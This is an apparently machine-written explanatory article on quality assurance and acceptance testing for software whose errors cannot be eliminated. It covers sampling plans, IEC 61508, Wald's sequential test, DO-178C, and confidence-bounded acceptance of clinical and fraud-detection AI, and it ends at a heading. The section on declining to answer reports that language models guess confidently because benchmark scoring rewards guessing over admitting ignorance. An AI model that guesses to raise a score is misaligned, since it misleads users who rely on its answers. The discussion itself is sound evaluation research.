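# Quality assurance and acceptance regimes for software with irreducible error rates

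## What an irreducible error rate is

Some software produces wrong outputs at a rate that its makers can lower but that no available repair can bring to zero. Most of this software learns from data, including speech recognisers, programs that read medical scans, and language models that generate text. The irreducible error rate of such a system is the share of its outputs that are still wrong after its makers have fixed the known faults. Buyers, certifiers and courts need an acceptance regime, which is a set of rules for deciding whether a system is good enough to use and who answers for its errors.

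Suppose a bank's fraud detector, which classifies each card payment as legitimate or fraudulent, is wrong on 2% of payments. An engineer who searches the code for the cause will find no faulty line, because the code multiplies and adds numbers as its designers intended. Each classification depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusted to fit many past payments as well as possible overall, and no single weight corresponds to a misclassified payment.

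By contrast, if a conventional program miscalculates interest in leap years, some line of it is wrong, and correcting that line removes every leap-year error at once. The failure rate then falls in steps as programmers fix more bugs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA Langley Research Center paper by Butler and Finelli, reproduces measurements of one program that failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was fixed, on about 11% after two and on 0.08% after six.

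The fraud detector also differs from a part that wears out. A relay sticks after some years because its metal fatigues, at a time that varies even between identical relays, and replacing it restores the original risk. Engineers call this random failure. Software doesn't fail this way because its faults are present from the first day and do not grow with use. Its failures are systematic, which means they are caused by the design and recur whenever the same conditions recur. If the detector misjudges a payment once, it will misjudge an identical payment every time, and a second copy installed as a backup will make the same mistake.

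### Why deterministic software fails at a rate

The element of chance in a deterministic program's failures comes from its inputs. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input, so it is either right or wrong on each one, and Butler and Finelli grant that to this extent its "reliability" means nothing. But nobody controls the order in which inputs arrive, and some of them trigger the program's faults, so failures occur irregularly, much as they would with worn parts.

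Their model gives every input the same probability p of producing a failure. The program then handles one input correctly with probability 1 − p and n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the fraud detector p is 0.02, so the chance of at least one error passes 50% by the 35th payment and reaches 87% by the hundredth. Even a very small p can make failure likely when a program handles many inputs. A control program that runs ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour, and with p at one in a million it has a 3.5% chance of failing within the hour and a 30% chance within ten hours. When p is small and the program handles K inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure within t hours is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt), which is also the formula for parts that fail at a constant rate. Engineers can therefore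 quote a failure rate per hour for software in continuous use. For a system that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown, they quote the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails the next time it is called on.

The model assumes that p is constant and that inputs are independent. Butler and Finelli point out that a p that changes over time would be even harder to estimate. Inputs are also not always independent in practice. Two sensor readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so real failures tend to come in clusters. Butler and Finelli use the model to argue that no practical amount of testing can confirm the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

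The error rate p depends on both the software and its operational profile, which is the range of inputs the system receives in use and how often each occurs. Suppose the fraud detector errs on 1% of domestic payments and 11% of foreign ones. If 10% of payments are foreign, the overall error rate is 2%. If the foreign share rises to 30% in a holiday month, the same program has an error rate of 4%.

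### Counting the errors

A single error rate also combines two kinds of mistake. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. The detector misses 50 of them (false negatives) and flags 1,950 legitimate payments (false positives), for a total of 2,000 errors, or 2%. A program that approved every payment would have a lower error rate, 1%, but would miss all 1,000 frauds.

For this reason, buyers usually set separate limits. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) turns the vague requirement that a detector "must not miss many fraudulent cases" into a recall of at least 95% and a false positive rate below 10%. Recall is the share of actual frauds that the system catches. The imaginary detector meets both limits, with a recall of exactly 95% and a false positive rate just under 2%, but two of every three of its alarms are false because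 legitimate payments so outnumber fraudulent ones. Albertini and colleagues consider ordinary pass/fail testing a poor fit for such systems, partly because testers often cannot specify one correct output for each input, only an acceptable range.

Any measured error rate comes from a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different figure. An upper confidence bound allows for this. It is a limit, calculated from the test results, that would lie above the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, such as 95%. If 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn payments have errors, the estimated rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.9%. A buyer who can tolerate at most 2.5% therefore can't yet conclude with 95% confidence that the software is within that limit.

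### Three senses of "irreducible"

People use the word for at least three situations, and they call for different responses.

One source of irreducible error is noise in the task itself. Some payments look alike in every field that the bank records, and a few of them are fraudulent. If 3 in 100 are, the best possible rule approves them all and is wrong 3% of the time. Statisticians call the error of the best possible rule, averaged over all inputs, the Bayes error. More training data or a larger model will not lower it, but new information can. For example, a field recording which device made the payment might separate the fraudulent payments from the rest. The Bayes error is therefore a lower limit only for a given set of recorded fields.

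Another source is the finite supply of training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for language models, whose confident falsehoods are called hallucinations. It considers a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training, where it learns the statistical distribution of a large body of text. Any such model can be turned into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model generates errors at a rate of at least twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and false statements, minus two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid to false statements, which is only 1 to 364 for a birthday. The second measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in real text, and ordinary training pushes it towards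 zero.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only the ones in its training text. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, one should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The proof assumes training text without errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect the many errors in real text to raise the error rate.

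Errors in this line of theory are not always what a buyer would call errors. In Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents can contain. *Innovation* (2026) observes that a model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors directly, which is closer to ordinary use.

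Developers can reduce some errors, but not one at a time. Retraining the fraud detector on one misjudged payment changes weights it uses to judge every other payment, so correcting that error may cause another. Broader changes work better, such as training on more data or using a better model. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The same company's DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spells the word letter by letter and reliably answers 1. Using a different kind of model removed the whole class of error without a specific fix for the letter D.

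A seller may describe all of these errors as irreducible. No competitor working from the same inputs could reduce errors caused by noise, but a competitor with more data could reduce those caused by a shortage of data, and errors of the wholesale kind may disappear with the seller's own next release. Whether a repair is available therefore always depends on the date and the budget.

### Declining to answer

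The error rate also depends on which outputs the designers allow. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, contrary to the common view that it is inevitable in general. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers, respond "I don't know" to all others, and never state a falsehood. Their bound still holds for such a program, which can avoid errors because its outputs no longer match the statistics of ordinary text.

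"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the guessing that persists in finished products to the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing always scores better than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used tests reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave partial credit. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points at a threshold of 90%. An answer that is right with probability q then earns q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when q exceeds t.

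A system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, and an automatic brake has no one to hand a hard case to. Statisticians therefore report the error rate among accepted inputs together with coverage, the share of inputs on which the system does not abstain. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes methods that keep the error rate among accepted inputs below a chosen limit with stated confidence.

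Current products differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model answered wrongly on half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

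Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high reasoning effort. Lack of knowledge does not explain the spread. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, guessed less, at 50%.

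The firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong answers, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%. One can calculate from the scores and rates how each model handled 100 questions and how the models would rank under the heavier nine-point penalty.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
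| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | −91 |

Opus answers the most questions correctly, Carbon has the best net score, and Argon overtakes Carbon once the penalty for a wrong answer is about four times the credit for a right one. The last column is a little unfair, since nobody told the models about the heavier penalty and they might have declined more often if they had known. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows the same tradeoff on an earlier version of the test. Argon's share of correct answers was 13 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but its net score was only one point lower, 42 to 43.

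The models in these comparisons differ in their effort settings and in much else besides how readily they decline, so the comparisons are not controlled experiments. They do suggest that part of the error rate a buyer sees is a design choice by developers, who had either particular consequences of error in mind or none at all.

### Who has to decide, and how

An error rate that will not fall to zero requires three decisions. A buyer must decide whether the rate is low enough for the intended use at the price. A certifier must decide whether to permit that use. When residual errors, which everyone expected after acceptance, injure someone or cost them money, a court, an insurer or the parties to a contract must decide who compensates them.

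There are four main views on how to decide whether to accept software. Statistical testing sets a tolerated error rate and checks a sample of outputs against it. Development assurance bases confidence in software on how engineers specified, built, reviewed and tested it, without assigning it a failure rate. Tolerance standards, used for medical devices, permit errors within stated limits on size or frequency, for example by requiring 95% of readings to fall within 15% of a reference value. Recent proposals for certifying AI are attempts to adapt these older methods to systems whose behaviour comes from training data.

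## Setting a tolerated failure rate and testing a sample against it

In statistical acceptance testing, a tester counts the errors in a random sample and accepts or rejects the software by a rule fixed beforehand. The best argument for the method is its openness. If the requirement is "below 1%, with 95% confidence", everyone affected can see what error rate the buyer will tolerate, and anyone with the software and a fresh sample can repeat the test. The tester doesn't need to know how the software works, which is useful when it has learned from data. Rival sellers face the same test however they built their products.

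### Sampling plans and their two risks

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the first widely used sampling plans at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, for telephone parts that arrived in lots too large to inspect piece by piece. An inspector draws n parts from a lot and accepts the lot if no more than c of them are defective. Dodge and Romig's best-known tables give the plans that require the least inspection while limiting the chance of accepting a lot at the worst tolerable defect rate to 10%. The US armed forces issued their own tables as Military Standard 105 in 1950. They withdrew it in 1995, but its scheme survives in the international standard ISO 2859-1 and its American counterpart, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4.

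Users of these standards look up a plan by its acceptable quality limit, which is the worst average defect rate that the buyer will tolerate over a long series of lots. A plan accepts most lots at that rate, and the small chance that it rejects one is the producer's risk. The consumer's risk is the chance that the plan accepts a lot at a higher rate that the buyer considers unacceptable. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true defect rate. It falls from 100% for a perfect lot towards zero for a very bad one. A larger sample makes the curve steeper, so a plan can reduce both risks at once.

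A software tester samples from the stream of cases the system will handle, rather than from a finite lot as an inspector would, so the sample has to follow the operational profile.

### Zero errors in 299 cases

The simplest plan allows no errors, so a system with error rate p passes a test of n cases with probability (1 − p)^n. The buyer wants this to be at most α for a system at the limit:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α.

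Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − p).

For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the formula gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 error-free cases. At 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is approximately 3/p.

A plan can also allow a few errors if the sample is larger. The tester finds the smallest sample for which a system with a true error rate of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of making the permitted number of errors or fewer. That takes 473 cases with one error allowed and 628 with two. The table shows how often a system would pass each test, depending on its true error rate.

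| Test | Passes at 0.1% | Passes at 0.5% | Passes at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 cases, no errors | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 cases, at most 1 error | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 cases, at most 2 errors | 97% | 39% | 5% |
| About 3,140 cases, at most 22 errors | almost always | 95% | 5% |

All four tests protect the buyer equally well against a system at the 1% limit, but they differ greatly in how often they reject a seller's system that is better than the limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% fails the 299-case test about 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.017%, some 58 times better than the limit. A seller whose system has a 0.5% rate must pay for a test ten times as long to get that chance. Where a doctor or engineer has to establish the right answer to each case, most of the cost is their time. The short test also causes the buyer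 to turn away many good systems.

Retesting weakens the buyer's protection. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, so a seller allowed ten attempts, each with a fresh sample, has about a 40% chance of getting it accepted. An acceptance rule therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or tighten the test with each one.

### The table in IEC 61508

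The zero-failure rule appears in IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions performed by electronics and software, such as shutting down an overheating chemical reactor. The standard grades these functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. Annex D of Part 7 gives guidance on how much failure-free operation is needed to support a claim about existing software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) show in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that about 4,600 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below one in a thousand, and about 3,000 give 95% confidence. Each tenfold reduction in the tolerated probability requires ten times as many demands, so very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing.

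The annex requires 4,600 demands for level 2, which covers failure probabilities from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, according to the copy of its table in Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). A level 2 system must therefore show that it reaches the low end of that range, one in a thousand. Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires only 460 demands for a claim of less than one in a hundred, so an assessor who confuses the two tables will get the number of demands wrong by a factor of ten.

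Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because assessors had told them of developers who simply put their operating hours into the formula. The formula holds only if the chance of failure is constant, each demand is independent of earlier ones, and someone detects every failure. The distribution of future inputs must also be identical to that of past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occurs now and then in a new installation, the software will fail there repeatedly despite its clean record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

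Daniels and Tudor reject the whole approach and prefer the one in aviation's DO-178C, which assigns no failure rates to software. One of their examples is a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and produces a wrong output when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. After 65,535 correct runs, a tester would claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about one in 20,000, but the next run would fail.

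The example is a fair warning about programs that carry information from one run to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood already exclude most of these. They require the software either to return to a known starting state after each demand, which would reset the counter, or to use its memory in a way that can count as part of the input. A temperature controller that stores recent readings to see how fast they are rising meets the second condition, because the series of readings can be treated as one input. The same reasoning applies to a fraud detector that looks at a cardholder's earlier purchases. A trained classifier whose weights stay fixed may suit the statistics better than much conventional control software does. Retraining it changes the software, though, and Daniels and Tudor point out that any change restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the old evidence.

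Detecting every failure is harder for learned software, because a wrong answer often looks like a right one. If reviewers miss one error in five, a system with a true error rate of 1% has a 9% chance, rather than 5%, of appearing error-free over 299 cases.

### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

With a fixed sample size, a tester must keep going even when the outcome is already obvious. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, found a way round this during the Second World War. In his sequential probability ratio test, the parties choose a target rate p₀, at which a system should pass, and a higher limit p₁, at which it should fail. After each case the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at p₁ than at p₀. For d errors in n cases, this ratio is

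(p₁/p₀)^d × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − d).

An error raises the ratio a lot, and a correct answer lowers it a little. If a is the producer's risk and b is the consumer's risk, the tester rejects the system when the ratio reaches (1 − b)/a and accepts it when the ratio falls to b/(1 − a). The tester takes another case while the ratio is between these limits. When both risks are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

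With a target error rate of 0.5% and a limit of 1%, each error doubles the ratio and each correct answer reduces it by about half a percent. A system that makes no errors passes after 585 cases, and each error adds about 139 cases to that number. Five errors within the first 108 cases lead to rejection. By Wald's approximations, the test takes an average of about 1,700 cases for a system at the target and about 1,360 for one at the limit. The fixed plan with the same two risks takes 3,140. Systems with error rates between the target and the limit take longest to test, about 2,500 cases on average.

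This saving depends on fixing the limits in advance. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Acceptance Testing* (2016) give an example of the informal alternative, in which an engineer checks whether a plate has the specified thickness. After five measurements, the average is off by an amount that chance alone would produce 14% of the time. Three more measurements reduce this to 1.4% and another three to below 0.2%, and the engineer stops because the answer is clear. Wald's limits allow for repeated looks at the data, but an engineer who stops whenever the figures look convincing will reject good plates more often than the final percentage suggests, because each look is another opportunity to be misled by chance.

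US voting-system standards use Wald's test to check how accurately machines read ballots. The test appears in *Qualification Test Design Criteria* (2001), an appendix to the federal standards, and a May 2005 draft of *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 1* (2005) gives the figures. The target is one error in 10,000,000 ballot positions (places where a voter can make a mark), the limit is one in 500,000, and the risks of wrongly failing and wrongly passing a machine are both 5%. Wald's formula then gives three thresholds for the test. A machine passes if it reads 1,549,703 positions without an error and fails if it makes an error before reading 26,997 correctly. If the first error comes between those points, the test continues, and the machine passes if it reaches 3,126,404 positions without a second error.

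According to the draft, a machine at the limit is more than accurate enough to identify the right winner in almost every election. A two-candidate contest with a million ballots has two million positions, so such a machine would misread about four.

The same draft sets a much weaker standard for breakdowns. Its example hardware test uses a minimum acceptable average of 45 hours between failures, equal to one typical period of use, with 30 hours of preparation and 15 hours of election operations. If breakdowns occur at a constant rate, a machine that just meets this minimum has a 28% chance of failing at least once during the 15 hours of election operations. According to the draft, some jurisdictions may find 45 hours unacceptable.

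The Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency responsible for the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, adopted Version 1.0 in December 2005. Its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0* (2021) moved guidance on testing and certification to a separate manual and added support for risk-limiting audits, in which officials check a random sample of paper ballots by hand after the election. Version 2.0 is still the latest that the Commission has adopted, but the systems from the manufacturer ES&S now in use are certified under Version 1.0, according to the company's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). ES&S has submitted two systems under Version 2.0, the first of which entered the certification programme in December 2025.

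### Testing only the cases a system answers

A system that may decline cases can sometimes meet a failure-rate limit it would otherwise miss. Its developer scores each answer for how reliable it seems and sends cases below a set threshold to a person. The acceptance test then covers only the remaining answers.

A developer who tries many thresholds on the same data will find some that look good by luck. To account for this, Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, tests for each threshold the hypothesis that the error rate among the answered cases is above the limit. The developer may use a threshold only if the data reject its hypothesis after a correction for the number of hypotheses. With 20 candidate thresholds, the simplest correction divides the 5% risk by 20, so showing an error rate below 1% takes 597 cases without an error instead of 299. An option that needs fewer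 cases is to fix the order beforehand, test the strictest threshold first and stop at the first one that fails.

Tan adds a minimum for coverage. If a system answers half of its cases, a sample of about 600 is needed to yield 299 answers, and showing that coverage is high enough requires its own confidence bound. The test result applies to one version of the system and one population of cases. It also limits only the average error rate, so a user can't infer from it whether a particular answer is right.

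*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies selective acceptance to medical diagnosis, using a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers. In most of the tests, the model questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and submits a diagnosis. The same model then rates, on a five-level scale, whether the evidence collected is sufficient for a diagnosis, without seeing its earlier diagnosis or reasoning. The half of the cases with the highest ratings skip review, and clinicians handle the rest.

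Before use, a hospital would check this arrangement on a calibration set of its own cases. The arrangement passes if the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of correct diagnoses among the accepted cases is at least 95%. If it fails, the model repeats each consultation five times and submits the consensus diagnosis. The hospital then accepts the cases on which the five runs agree most. If that also fails, clinicians review every case.

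Under the main rule, 52 accepted cases with no errors are enough. The exact zero-failure formula would require 59, but Qiu and colleagues use the Wilson bound, an approximate confidence bound. It is slightly lenient here, since a model that is right exactly 95% of the time has a 7% chance of getting 52 cases in a row right. Their stricter rule requires at least 73 cases. The procedure has two chances to pass on the same data, which can double the risk of wrongful acceptance, so the stricter rule halves the risk allowed at each attempt.

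Qiu and colleagues simulated this check 200 times on each of four sets of past cases, randomly splitting the set into calibration and test parts each time. The last column of the table shows how often the single-consultation version passed.

| Cases | Correct overall | Correct in accepted half | Passed calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions (551) | 84% | 98.9% | 98% |
| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 81% | 96.7% | 17.5% |
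| Two liver cancers (181) | 92% | 98.9% | 28% |
| Open cases across specialties (274) | 48% | 55.5% | 0%, even with a 90% target |

The liver cancer result illustrates producer's risk. The model did as well on the accepted liver cases as on the accepted acute ones, but it had only about 60 of them for calibration instead of 150, and with 60 a single error leads to rejection. Every accepted liver case was also the more common of the two cancers, so the guarantee would have been narrower than it looks. For abdominal pain, the five-consultation version was usually used instead. The whole procedure then passed calibration and met the 95% target on the test part in 96% of the splits, and it passed calibration but missed the target in 3.5%. It used the equivalent of about 4.5 consultations per patient on average.

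Raising the target from 95% to 98% sent all cases to clinicians in more than 85% of the splits for both the acute and abdominal sets. Even for the acute conditions, where 98.9% of accepted answers were correct, 150 accepted cases are too few, because a single error fails the test.

Qiu and colleagues also tried a lenient rule with about 84% confidence on liver records from which they had removed the radiologists' conclusions. The model passed in 22.5% of the splits but missed the target on the test part in every one of those. This follows largely from the design. The accepted half contained about five errors in total, so when the calibration part had almost none of them, the test part had nearly all of them. The problem affects the abdominal pain and acute results less because those sets are larger, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge it for all of their splits.

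A bigger worry is that, in the main analyses, the same small model that made the diagnoses also graded them, with access to the reference diagnosis. A larger model agreed with its grades on 99.5% of the acute cases but on only 96 of 100 sampled abdominal cases. When the target allows 5% of answers to be wrong, a 4% disagreement about which ones are wrong could determine whether the target is met.

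### A capability index for AI products

The method that Albertini and colleagues call Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness packages the same ideas for companies without a statistician. It has four steps. The company first sets a limit for a measure such as recall. It then draws a test sample that keeps the real proportions of important groups, for example domestic and foreign payments. In the third step, a computer draws 1,000 new samples of the same size from the test results, with replacement, and calculates the measure for each. This technique, known as bootstrapping, shows how much the measure might vary from sample to sample and yields a 95% confidence interval. The last step is to calculate a capability index, which for a minimum requirement is

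(average − limit)/(average − lower end of the interval).

Albertini and colleagues borrowed the index from manufacturing. They consider a system unacceptable below 1, minimally capable at 1 and excellent above 2.

The index is above 1 exactly when the lower end of the interval is above the limit, so a threshold of 1 adds nothing to an ordinary confidence bound. Higher values are hard to interpret because they depend on the sample size. The manufacturing index divides by the variation between individual products, which stays the same however many are measured, while the AI version divides by the uncertainty of an average, which shrinks as the sample grows. With four times as many test cases and the same share of correct answers, the index roughly doubles although the system has not improved.

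Albertini and colleagues tried the method on two industrial systems. One estimates the free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms from photographs, and its owner required acceptable estimates for at least 70% of images. The system succeeded on 35 of 42 images, or 83%. The bootstrap interval ran from 71.4% to 92.9%, which gives an index of 1.12, and Albertini and colleagues concluded that the system could be considered for deployment with continued monitoring. An exact calculation gives a less favourable result. A system with a true success rate of 70% would do at least this well 3.8% of the time, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves on each side, so the exact interval extends below the required 70%, to just under 69%. With only 42 images, the choice of formula therefore decides whether the system meets the two-sided standard that Albertini and colleagues chose,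 although it would pass a one-sided test at 95% confidence even by the exact calculation.

The other system detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98% of frauds. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1%, and received an index of 1.98. The reported interval, from 98.55% to 99.67%, is nearly three times as wide as expected for that many frauds and would fit a sample of about 1,100. With the narrower interval, the index would be above 5. The system passes comfortably either way, but the difference shows that a move from "minimum" to "excellent" may have little to do with the product. The index also covered only missed frauds. The system raised 10,365 false alarms, more than the frauds it caught, and the company had set no limit on false alarms in the test.

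Albertini and colleagues evaluated the method by presenting both results to four AI specialists and interviewing them. All four fully or partly agreed that each step was suitable, and all said they intended to use or recommend the method. Two had led the projects under test and supplied the data, which Albertini and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the evaluation. One specialist questioned what the index adds when a system is clearly above or below its limit, and another objected that a sample in realistic proportions may contain too few frauds to test properly. Both systems are in production, but the study did not track them there, so it offers no evidence that a higher index predicts fewer errors in use.

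## Judging how the software was built and argued for

Statistical acceptance testing measures how software behaves without examining its design. Development assurance looks for faults in the design itself, on the grounds that every software failure comes from one. Removing a fault prevents all the failures it would have caused, whereas a tester who sees no failures learns only that any remaining faults are seldom triggered.

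### The case for examining the design

Design evidence becomes more valuable the more often people use the software. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider an airliner type with 400 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in all. US guidance requires that no catastrophic equipment failure be expected in the life of the whole fleet. If testers showed that a flight-critical program fails on at most one flight in 10 million, the fleet could still have a 30% chance of at least one failure. By the 3/p rule, showing this would also take about 30 million failure-free flights, about eight times as many as the fleet will ever make.

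Suppose instead that engineers could show a 90% probability that the program contains no fault capable of causing such a failure. The chance of a failure would then be at most 10%, however many flights the fleet made. If P is the probability that the program is free of such faults, and p is its failure probability per flight if it is not, the chance of T flights without a failure is

P + (1 − P)(1 − p)^T.

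The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first stays the same. For a car model that makes 3 billion trips, even a failure probability of one in a billion per trip leaves only a 5% chance of no failures, so only a high P can make failure-free operation likely. By contrast, if a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system has to act twice a year for 30 years, a failure probability of one in 1,000 each time gives it a 94% chance of never failing, and testers can realistically demonstrate a failure probability that low.

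P is hard to estimate because an assessor would need to know how many similar programs, built by the same methods, turned out to have no faults, and Bertolino and Strigini wrote that nobody was collecting such figures. They considered a P above 90% plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and for specific kinds of failure that a mathematical proof excludes. A high P also does not indicate how badly the program will behave if it does have a fault. The guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket contained a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

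### How aviation certifies software

Certification starts with the aircraft. Engineers list the ways each of its functions could fail and rate the worst credible effect of each failure. The severity of that effect determines a limit on how often the failure may occur and a development assurance level for the software involved. The software standard is DO-178C, which the US aviation standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published in 2011. The table gives the usual limits for large airliners and the number of objectives the developer must meet at each level.

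| Worst effect of failure | Limit per flight hour | Level | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No set amount |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | No set amount |

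The developer writes requirements for the software, then refines them until a programmer can turn them directly into code. At the higher levels, records link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Reviewers examine the requirements, design, code and tests, and at level A someone other than the author must do many of these checks.

Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If the tests missed some code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. Suppose a program deploys the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft stop, only if the left and right wheels both carry weight. One test with both wheels loaded may execute every statement. Covering both outcomes of the decision takes a second test in which the spoilers stay shut. Level A also requires the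 tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: both wheels loaded, only the left, and only the right.

Software that meets all 71 DO-178C objectives cannot be assumed to have a failure rate of one in a billion. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and it gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development records because the available methods did not provide "results in which confidence can be placed". When engineers calculate how component failures could combine to cause an accident, they include hardware failures but leave out software errors, in effect assuming that the software does what its requirements specify.

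IEC 61508 sets a target failure probability for each safety function but, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, does not require developers to demonstrate that the software achieves its share of the target. It recommends development methods instead. Bertolino and Strigini consider it unjustifiable to claim that following the methods for a given safety integrity level assures the failure rate for that level.

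### The dispute over failure statistics

Daniels and Tudor wrote their 2022 critique of software failure statistics partly because industry was lobbying regulators to accept off-the-shelf software based on its service history. They mainly object that a program's chance of failure is rarely the same each time it runs. Besides the counter that fails on run 65,536, they describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The standard formula then gives 95% confidence that it fails less than once in about 11,700 hours, even though it will fail the next day.

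Daniels and Tudor add that a million copies running for an hour each produce the same total running time as one copy running for a million hours, but testing the million copies gives no evidence about what happens in the second hour. Faults also cluster. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had no known defects, so finding one defect in a component is a reason to expect more there. Daniels and Tudor know of no failure model that accounts for this.

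Ladkin and Littlewood's earlier paper anticipates much of this. They agree that software fails systematically but treat its failures as random in effect, because its future inputs are uncertain. The leap-day program breaks their rule that future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, because the record contains no 29 February and the future does. In one of their examples, a developer has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. Each run from start-up to shutdown counts as a single input, consisting of everything the system received during the run, and that sequence is unlikely ever to recur. How anyone could show that future runs will match the recorded ones "remains a mystery" to them.

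The two sides therefore reject many of the same claims. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may suit a simple interlock that stores nothing between runs. Their leap-day example still shows a practical weakness in the reply, because an assessor needs to know the design to realise that the date matters and check whether the record covers it. Ladkin and Littlewood concede that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough and that assessors usually need to know the software's architecture. But they consider such knowledge "rarely if ever sufficient" by itself, and the two sides mainly disagree about this. Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to use both kinds of evidence by combining a prior belief that the software is fault-free with a record of failure-free operation.

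Daniels and Tudor would rather strengthen the design evidence with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software meets its requirements. They cite a 2018 trial at Warwick University in which engineers looked for 48 errors planted in six automotive functions. A formal tool from D-RisQ, Tudor's company, found all 48 and another that nobody had planted, in 60–80% less time. Human reviewers and a rival tool also found all 48, so the trial is better evidence that formal methods save time than that they make software safer.

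### The safety record and the 737 MAX

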